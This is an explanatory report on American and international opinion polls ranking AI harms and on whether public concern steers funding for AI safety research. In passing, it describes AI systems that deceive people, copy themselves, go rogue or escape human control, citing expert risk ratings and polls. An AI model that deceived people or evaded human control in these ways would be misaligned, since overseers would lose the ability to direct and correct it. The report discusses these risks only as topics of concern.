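# Which AI harms the public ranks first, and whether that ranking shapes funding for safety research

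## Background: near-term harms, existential risk and who pays for safety research

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask people how much they worry about each of several possible harms, from job loss and fraud to human extinction. Pollsters have run many of these surveys since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and AI became widely discussed. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies have meanwhile been paying researchers to prevent some of the same harms. One might expect this funding to roughly match public concern. Whether it does is a sensitive question, because researchers who study one kind of harm often suspect that attention to another comes at their expense.

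### Near-term, catastrophic and existential

Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or that people expect within a few years, such as job loss, fraud, misinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and harm to children. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes much the same definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. The definition also covers a world in which everybody survives but lives under a permanent dictatorship.

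Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. An engineered pandemic that killed two hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover, so it would not be an existential one. Many funders describe their aim as reducing catastrophic risk, so a poll question about extinction covers only part of that aim.

Other terms describe how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that people cause with AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. AI safety research tries to make systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, while AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use. The two fields developed largely separately.

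Near-term and existential harms are hard to separate in actual cases such as cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, found that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If a hospital loses its patient records to such an attack, that is a near-term harm, but the same skill used against a country's power grid could be a catastrophe. Research on AI-aided hacking gives some protection against both, so a foundation's grant for it is hard to assign to a single category.

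Concentration of power is even harder to classify as a near-term harm or an existential risk. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, warned that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American AI market, according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. That is an ordinary competition problem, which regulators have handled for a century. But if a few firms or one government gained an irreversible lead, the result would start to resemble Ord's permanent loss of prospects, and there is no obvious point at which the first problem becomes the second.

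Kasirzadeh gives a general account of such cases. Most writers on existential risk imagine a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. She proposes an additional "accumulative" path, in which disruptions to markets, elections and public trust build up and make one another harder to repair, until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her argument is theoretical and does little to establish how likely this is. If she is right, though, some work on misinformation is also work on existential risk, even if grant applications don't describe it that way.

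Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They kept scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, which already hurt people, but left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Because "AI safety" can refer to different sets of harms, anyone adding up funding under that label has to check what each funder includes.

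### How the dispute became public

Researchers had argued about these priorities for years, mostly among themselves, before an open letter brought the argument into the newspapers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter, eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A single paragraph covers propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation. The letter also called for watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research.

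The letter calling for an AI pause also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, endorsed some of the letter's requests, including watermarking, but criticized its "fearmongering and AI hype". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their reply at length. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Myers West made the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation people need now.

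Two months later, on 30 May 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation. The release cited a poll as a sign of growing public worry, so public opinion was part of the case for taking extinction seriously from the beginning.

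Critics responded on political grounds as much as scientific ones. Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that talk of all-powerful machines fuels a race between nations, which suits technology firms, and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that they would rather regulators dealt with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

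The camps overlapped more than the headlines suggested. Over 250 members of the main AI ethics conference, FAccT, signed a statement urging policymakers to build on existing research into harms. Both Gebru and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk signed it. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that a working group around Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, held that present harms and uncertain future ones both needed urgent attention.

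Official interest in existential risk has since fluctuated. Policymakers turned away from it at the 2025 summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. A Future of Life Institute petition from the same year, with more than 134,000 signatures so far, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

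### Who pays and who decides

Money for research on AI's harms comes from governments, philanthropists, companies and universities, and different people hold the purse in each.

Legislators set the totals for public money, ministries and agencies divide it, and panels of scientists commonly pick the projects. Voters have some influence over the totals and very little over the choice of projects. Living donors, or a foundation's board and staff, allocate philanthropic money without needing voters' approval. The Musk Foundation, for instance, gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In companies, executives decide under scrutiny from investors and customers, and most of the money goes to salaries and computing power rather than grants.

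Universities are a fourth source of funding. They help decide what gets studied, because academics choose their own topics and departments choose whom to hire. But much of their project money comes from the other three sources, so adding all four together would count some of it twice. Companies can also influence research done elsewhere by funding it. Hanna and Bender object to this influence when they criticize academic groups that take disproportionate industry funding.

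### From worry to research

For public opinion to shape research funding, several steps must all happen. People must worry about a harm (concern), and that worry must make AI matter to them alongside issues such as inflation or health care (salience). They, or groups acting for them, must then put pressure on decision-makers. The decision-makers must move money, and researchers must do different work with it.

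For the *ranking* of harms to matter, it must also affect how funding is divided among them. Pollsters get a ranking by comparing people's ratings of each harm or by making people choose between harms. Suppose worry about jobs led a government to double its spending on AI research, and officials gave the extra money to research on biological weapons risks. Public opinion would have raised total spending, but the ranking would not have affected where the money went.

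Repeated interviews could show that concern about AI leads to salience if worry about AI rose first and AI then climbed the list of national problems. Many studies don't provide this evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard on the danger of extinction. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. The respondents had chosen to attend, and nobody asked them whether AI now outweighed other issues when they voted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked people in five countries about AI and other issues. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment, although more than half were concerned about its effect on jobs.

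Public pressure can be traced through letters to legislators, campaign promises, lobbying by unions or parents' groups, and election results. Public consultations are one of the better documented channels. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared official calls for comment on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and more than half of the Colombian ones came from academics. None of the governments had advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to the comments. The study suggests that consultations give the public very little influence, but it cannot show that public opinion has none, since politicians also read polls and fear elections.

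The next step is to show that public pressure affected the budget, and dates are the most important evidence. The pressure has to come before the decision, and the money has to go to the harm that people pressed about. Speeches or committee papers in which officials give public demand as their reason would help, though politicians often credit the public for things they planned to do anyway. A similar agency or country that faced no such pressure would be a useful comparison. Finally, the new money has to produce research that would not otherwise exist. New posts and research groups are better evidence of that than new project titles, because academics can easily redescribe existing work to fit a call for proposals.

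Donors and companies can skip some of these steps by reacting to polls directly. If the public ranks a harm low, that may even attract funding from philanthropists who look for neglected problems.

Factors other than public opinion, such as expert opinion, could also shape funding. Kestin and Soares compare their audience with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Those figures might alarm a minister enough to fund safety research whatever the public thinks. The two influences are easiest to separate where experts and the public rank the harms differently, because funding can then match only one ranking.

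Donors' own convictions are another influence on funding. Timing is the best test of this, and the Musk Foundation's gift came before ChatGPT and most of the polling. Companies would also do some safety research even if voters were indifferent, because they want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass their customers. Firms also have influence with government. Aaronson and Moreno point out that officials rely on experts who built AI systems or invested in them.

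Incidents are the most troublesome rival explanation for funding decisions, because they can alarm the public and officials at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides among young people who had confided in chatbots. If a research programme on children and chatbots follows, public alarm may have caused it, or officials may have been just as horrified by the same stories.

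### When policy follows opinion

Political scientists have studied this chain for decades in older fields such as defence and welfare, and they disagree about how well it holds.

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien give the most hopeful account, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). They treat the public as a thermostat. Let P be the amount of policy, usually spending, and P* the amount that people want. Pollsters rarely measure P* itself. They ask whether the government spends too much or too little, which gives the relative preference R:

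R = P* − P

Two predictions follow. When spending rises and tastes stay put, R should fall, as a thermostat stops calling for heat in a warm room. And if governments listen, a high R in one year should lead to more spending in the next:

change in P = a + b × (last year's R) + c × (party in power)

A positive b means policy responds to opinion even after accounting for which party governs. Soroka and Wlezien found both patterns in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the patterns were stronger for issues people care about.

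In the case of AI, worry about a harm is not the same as the model's R, because someone may be very worried about misinformation and still want the government to spend nothing on it. A government that responds well should reduce demand for more spending, so falling worry alongside rising budgets could be a sign that the system works. Americans' support for spending in different social fields also tends to rise and fall together, so legislators may notice the general mood but miss how the public ranks the harms.

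The main objection is that voters must have some idea of what the government is doing before they can react to it. They plausibly do for defence, but very few people could guess what their government spends on AI safety research to within a factor of ten.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and organised interest groups. After controlling for the other two groups, they found that middle-income people had almost no independent influence. If that holds for AI, policy tilts towards the views of people who are less worried, because Trippenbach and colleagues found optimism about AI concentrated among better-off people and men.

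Critics reply that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things, which makes their influence very hard to separate. Soroka, Wlezien and Alexander Branham re-examined the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. When the groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. So the middle class often gets what it wants, though perhaps because it happens to agree with the rich.

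*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by Pepper Culpepper, may best explain AI research budgets. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While voters ignored the subject, managers of large firms generally got the rules they wanted, because they had expertise and sat on the committees that drafted them. Once an issue draws public attention, politicians have a reason to overrule the managers. Trippenbach and colleagues start from a similar premise and conclude that campaigners should draw more public attention to AI by talking about jobs and children. They are campaigners themselves, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

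The organised interests in AI include companies and also the nonprofits and researchers who worry about extinction. Quiet politics could therefore direct money to research on existential risk even if most voters rank that risk last.

The usual objection to Culpepper is that firms themselves affect salience, because they work to keep some issues out of public view. Firms also win many fights that the public follows closely. An issue can also be salient without the public following its details. Voters may come to care a great deal about AI and still never hear how an agency divides its research budget.

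## Surveys: which AI harms people put first

The largest recent survey of Americans' fears about AI comes from Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, meaning that people who rely on AI lose the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). No other harm worried a majority.

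Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than the prospect of AI "going rogue". A rogue AI destroying civilisation comes last on Anthropic's chart, with 27% of Americans worried about it, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

With so many respondents, the margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain the order of the top three. Job loss also came first in every state, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). The bigger uncertainty is who should count as "worried". Anthropic counted everyone who chose any of the top four points on the scale, so the 64% includes people who are only somewhat worried. With a stricter cut-off, a harm that fewer people fear, but fear intensely, might rank higher. Anthropic also chose the 20 harms. It has an obvious interest in the results, though an AI company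 has little reason to exaggerate public fear of job loss.

People who use AI heavily tend to worry less. Among those who use it at work every day, 54% feared job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all. The pattern is similar for dependency on AI. About a fifth of the people who worried about it would feel much disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

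Many respondents may be thinking of other people when they answer. In an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on themselves (Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*).

### Different lists, different winners

Hacking came first in a poll that ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October 2026. They questioned 2,545 adults, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), and asked them to rate the risk that the growth of AI would lead to various outcomes. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Job loss followed at 65%, then people losing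 the ability to make their own decisions (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%).

Job loss scored about as high here as in Anthropic's survey, but it came second because the pollsters had also listed hacking. Their five risks did not include misinformation. The questions also differed, since ABC News and its partners asked about risk and Anthropic asked about worry. A person can be quite sure that criminals will use AI to hack a bank and still not worry about it, because the bank will probably refund the money.

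In April 2026, Fox News pollsters asked voters whether AI mostly helps or mostly hurts various parts of life, and privacy drew the most "hurts" answers (Balara, 2026). On privacy, 63% answered "hurts" and 13% "helps", compared with 56% and 21% on job creation and 42% and 27% on the national economy. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the top concerns were misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, and fewer people were concerned about threats to human civilisation.

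Clearer Thinking's respondents were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth of 16. The most unusual top concern was higher electricity costs, in a Politico poll reported by Draeger (2026) in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In that poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss.

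| Poll | Respondents | What they had to do | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, Nov–Dec 2025 | Rate their worry about each of 20 harms | Job loss (64% worried) |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 2,545 US adults, Oct 2026 | Rate the risk of each outcome | Hacking (73% "high risk") |
| Clearer Thinking, in Travis M. | 403 US participants, Oct 2025 | Read about each of 16 concerns, then rate it from 0 to 4 | Misinformation |
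| Fox News, in Balara | US voters, April 2026 | Say whether AI helps or hurts each part of life | Privacy (63% "hurts") |
| Politico, in Draeger | Americans, reported Feb 2026 | Name their biggest concern | Electricity costs (29%) |

Job loss ranks first in only one of these five polls, but it never ranks lower than fourth. It is the public's most consistent concern across the polls.

Whether the other harms rank first depends more on which options the pollster offered. Electricity costs could not have come first in the Clearer Thinking study because they weren't on the list. Travis M. names other worries that the study left out, including data centers' energy and water use and children's access to inappropriate content. The omission of children matters especially because laws and lawsuits about children and chatbots have been prominent, and someone relying on this list would conclude that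 the public had no view on the subject.

Existential risk ranks low in every poll that lists it with other harms. Extinction came last of the five risks in the ABC News poll. In the Clearer Thinking poll, superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, came 13th, even though respondents had just read a description that ended with the possible end of all life on Earth.

But some other harms that people rank may include what philosophers call existential risk. Clearer Thinking's respondents ranked authoritarian control third, concentration of power fifth and gradually handing decisions over to AI seventh. Authoritarian control would qualify if it became permanent, though respondents probably had something milder in mind, such as facial recognition in a stadium, one of the examples they had read. Even so, a poll that offers extinction as its only existential risk will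 miss people who most fear permanent authoritarian control.

### How the format changes the order

People who rate each harm separately can say they are worried about all of them. In the Clearer Thinking study, 15 of the 16 concerns had an average above "somewhat concerned", and the exception was the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. Because the averages were so close together, the ranking is uncertain. The top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, but many neighbours on the list had overlapping 95% confidence intervals (the range of plausible values for each average, given the sample). Superintelligence could easily have ranked a few places higher or lower with a different 403 people.

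The way a survey describes each harm can also affect the results when respondents rate harms separately. The passage on scams told respondents about criminals who clone a child's voice and call the parents for money. The passage on jobs opened with the spinning jenny, which Travis M. calls a weaving machine from the 1700s. The scam passage may well have frightened people more. Respondents were no more concerned about AI overall at the end of the study than at the start, which suggests that the passages had little effect on their general level of concern. The passages could still have changed the order of the harms if some raised concern and others lowered it.

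Asking people to pick three items forces them to make trade-offs, and it also produces much smaller percentages. Anthropic used this format for people's *hopes* about AI. Respondents picked up to three of 17, and 48% picked curing diseases such as cancer. It would be a mistake to conclude that fear of job loss, at 64%, is more common than hope for cures. If everybody picks three of 17 hopes, the average hope gets

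3 ÷ 17 ≈ 18%

so 48% is nearly three times the average. With separate ratings there is no such limit, and all 20 fears could in principle have reached 100%. Anthropic itself warns readers not to compare the two sets of numbers.

Question format matters most for harms that many people would put in the middle of their list, where two accurate polls can produce very different numbers. Suppose a hundred people all consider extinction the fourth-worst of 20 harms. If a poll asks them to pick the worst three, nobody picks extinction. If it asks them to rate each harm separately, and they are all at least somewhat worried about their top five, 100% report being worried about extinction.

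Asking people to pick a single item also splits the vote among similar options. Electricity costs and blackouts together took 53% in the Politico poll. If the pollsters had combined them, "electricity" would have beaten job loss by more than two to one. Dividing job loss into losing one's own job and mass unemployment might have left very few votes for either. Draeger also reports the result alongside questions about new data centers and monthly energy bills. If respondents had just answered those, they would already have been thinking about electricity.

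The help-or-hurt format that Fox News used measures the direction of an effect but gives little information about its size. A voter who thinks AI slightly erodes privacy but may abolish most paid work would answer "hurts" both times. Privacy may rank first because hardly anyone can think of a way AI improves it, whereas some expect AI to create jobs.

Survey results depend partly on whether people are offered a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys of general attitudes to AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Pollsters who leave out the middle answer push those people to one side or the other. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so overall attitudes depend much less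 on wording than the ranking of particular harms does.

An open question avoids the problem of the list because people name harms in their own words, but someone then has to sort the answers into groups. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk with UK residents about AI, 32% brought up misuse and harms, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. The second group of concerns had more mentions overall, evidently because the people who raised them did so repeatedly, so the top concern depends on whether one counts people or mentions. The groups are also so broad that they overlap. Using a cloned voice to trick a parent is a misuse of AI, and many people would call it a social impact too.

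Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* asked open questions of a far larger but less representative sample. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's own users in 159 countries. Job loss and cognitive dependency were again among the top fears, which is some evidence that Anthropic's list did not create them. But Claude users don't represent the whole public, and people who avoid AI worry more.

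### Concerned about survival, more worried about people

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

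The two results are consistent, because the first question measures concern about one harm by itself and the second compares two harms. A person can be very concerned that AI could wipe out humanity and even more concerned about what a hostile government might do with AI. But someone could quote only the first result to stress existential risk, or only the second to play it down.

She has plenty of company. The two groups add up to 125% of respondents, so at least 25% of all respondents must belong to both:

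73% + 52% − 100% = 25%

That is the minimum, and the true overlap is probably larger. Only 33% of respondents chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% were concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents.

The forced choice is also a poor test of whether people put near-term harms above existential risk, because both options concern harm "to humanity". The first option would include a terrorist using AI to design a plague, which could be a catastrophic or even existential risk. The 52% therefore expressed a view about who or what will do the damage, but very little about how bad it will be or how soon it will happen. Misuse is ahead of loss of control in this poll, as it was in Anthropic's, but misuse includes a good deal of what safety researchers study.

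Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher than the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC News poll two weeks later. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes. The median AI researcher in the survey that Kestin and Soares cite put the chance of an outcome about that bad at 5%. Someone who agreed with that estimate would have good reason to be concerned but would probably not call the risk high. The share who told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned, 38%, is close to the ABC News figure.

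Anthropic's 27% is lower than both. Its survey listed 19 other harms and took place almost a year earlier. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents. CBS News had also polled on the subject that month, and its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The gap between 27% and 73% may therefore reflect a change in opinion as well as the difference in questions, and only repeated surveys with the same wording can separate the two.

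### What people fear and what they want done

A legislator deciding on a budget needs to know what people want the government to do, which may differ from what they fear most. Anthropic asked about both. When asked how heavily government should be involved in eight areas of AI, respondents put privacy first (56%), followed by child safety (52%) and legal liability for harm (49%). None of these was among their top three fears. Perhaps people fear for their jobs but doubt that the government can save them, whereas they can easily imagine a privacy law.

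The fear of losing control of AI scores much higher in this kind of question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Around half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

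Americans rank losing control of AI last among their worries, but about level with jobs when they rate the government's duties. This may be partly because almost anybody can endorse human control as a goal. A person can want the government to prevent a takeover without thinking one likely. "Human control" also covers ordinary matters, such as whether a doctor can overrule a diagnostic program, so the eight in ten Americans who support it do not necessarily fear a rogue superintelligence.

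These questions have the same weakness as separate ratings, because people can call every goal very important without choosing among them. Majorities also wanted the government both to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy, goals that may conflict. A better question would ask people to divide a fixed research budget among the harms. Their answers would show whether the public wants to spend the most on the harms it fears most or on those where research could do the most good.

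### Other countries

Most of the detailed polling is American. The broadest recent exception is a survey by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that the most common fears included job displacement, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

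Existential risk ranks noticeably higher here than in the American rating lists. The way people answered seems a more likely reason than national differences, since the United States was among the 15 countries. Films and news stories have made the idea of machines taking over familiar, so it may come to mind quickly when people describe their fears. The same people might place it below job loss if a pollster asked them to rate both.

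Attitudes toward AI differ widely between countries. In Public First's survey, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, also shows more optimism in Southeast Asia than in North America or Europe. People in Southeast Asia also have more trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

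The usual explanation is that office workers in rich countries see AI as competition for jobs they already have, while many people in fast-growing economies expect it to create opportunities. If so, job loss should rank lower in Nigeria than in Canada. A country's overall optimism can't confirm this, however, because a Nigerian who expects AI to do a lot of good may still rank unemployment first among its possible harms.

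The survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used covers only richer countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Their campaigning group, the Seismic Foundation, published it in June 2025. They found widespread concern about jobs, which fits the American results. The survey is less useful on the exact order of harms, because the foundation was mainly interested in how AI compares with other political issues and which messages might mobilise people.

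### Where experts disagree with the public

Experts put weapons and cyberattacks much closer to the top. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and then revise their own. This helps remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and keeps famous participants from swaying the rest by reputation.

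The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 26.8% chance of causing harm on that scale, the centralization of power 23.5%, and disinformation 22.1%. They gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities, a category for AI systems that can deceive people, spread copies of themselves or help design weapons.

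Even among experts, the order depends on the measure. Dangerous capabilities tied for first in average severity with competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Yet the experts gave the race only a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Presumably they expected it to do serious harm more reliably, with fewer extreme outcomes. The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under weapons or dangerous capabilities, just as an angry electricity customer could have chosen either of two answers in the Politico poll.

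These percentages also include catastrophes far less severe than extinction. A bad cyberattack on the financial system could cause a $100 billion loss without killing anybody, so the percentages do not show that experts share the fears in the 2023 extinction statement. They cover only five years, so they leave out much of the concern of anyone who expects AI to become most dangerous in the 2030s.

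Experts and the public share several of their main concerns. Disinformation is near the top of both lists. Authoritarian control came third in the Clearer Thinking study, and experts gave the centralization of power the second-highest chance of catastrophe of the figures above. Inequality and unemployment was not in the experts' top five for severity, but it was one of only five risks that they still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical precautions. Competitive dynamics is the expert concern most clearly missing from the public's list. None of Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns resembles it, probably because a race between developers is a cause of harm, and pollsters mostly ask people about harms themselves.

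Saeri and colleagues asked about severity, while most pollsters ask about worry, so some of the remaining differences may come from the questions. The Pew Research Center avoided that problem by asking the public and AI experts the same questions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its experts worked in AI in the United States, and the interviews took place in 2024. Job loss left 56% of the public and 25% of the experts extremely or very concerned. The two groups were much closer on people getting inaccurate information from AI, at 66% and 70%. Stanford HAI, which draws on Pew's work, also finds wide gaps between experts and the public over employment, the economy and health care.

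Pew's experts may know more than the public about what AI can do, but they also have unusually good prospects in an economy that runs on it. A call-centre worker who expects to lose her job to a chatbot may understand her employer better than a machine-learning professor does. Whichever group is right, research on jobs is a useful place to look for the public's influence on funding, because the public worries about jobs much more than Pew's experts do. A grant for research on misinformation would be much weaker evidence of that influence, since both groups would have asked for it.

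## Repeated surveys: how the ranking has changed since 2022

A difference between two polls is good evidence of a change in opinion only if both pollsters asked the same question. In an early 2026 presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research reported that 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44% were optimistic about its "future development". If two firms had published those figures a year apart, they would have looked like a sharp rise in optimism. Our World in Data, a research publication, says that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. The best of it is American, and much of it starts only in 2023.

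### General concern and jobs

The Pew Research Center has the longest series of surveys. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Nearly all of that rise happened within eight months. Pew Research Center (2025) reports 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% at the start of August 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. December 2022 is a better starting point than 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

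The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Worry about jobs may partly explain the rise among young adults. The share of them who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

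Americans as a whole have also become more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. McClain and Park report that the share of all adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The steepest rise is in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. These three pollsters use different wording and time horizons, so a quirk of one question is unlikely to have produced the trend.

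The apparent trend can depend on the starting year, however. Gallup's figure for jobs fell from 75% to 73% before its latest rise, so it has risen less over the whole series than in the last year. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell further, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but rose to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level.

Some of the growth in negative answers comes from people making up their minds. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on day-to-day life, the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points in a year, from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, and the other 7 came from people who had previously given no opinion. On jobs, by contrast, most of the movement came from people who had held a view. The shares expecting more jobs and expecting no difference each fell by 6 points.

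Expecting job losses is also different from worrying about them. Over almost the same months as Quinnipiac's 14-point rise, the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs went from 48% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 45% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a fall within the margin of error. The share expecting fewer jobs in the United States did rise in YouGov's polls, from 54% in *Views on AI* (2023) to 57% in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and 64% in spring 2026, though YouGov had changed a few words of the question by then.

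People may have become surer that AI will reduce the number of jobs without becoming more upset about it, because they expect other people to lose them. YouGov (2025) found that 35% of workers were concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, the same as in July 2023, and the figure was 36% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac's results varied more, with 24% of employed people at least somewhat concerned in 2023 that AI would make their job obsolete, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Even the highest of these figures is less than half the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

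### Fear of extinction fell and then came back

YouGov has asked since April 2023 how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and continued to fall until late 2024, when it reached 36%, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs.

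| When YouGov asked | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% | YouGov |
| March 2024 | 15% | 39% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 14% | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 45% | YouGov |

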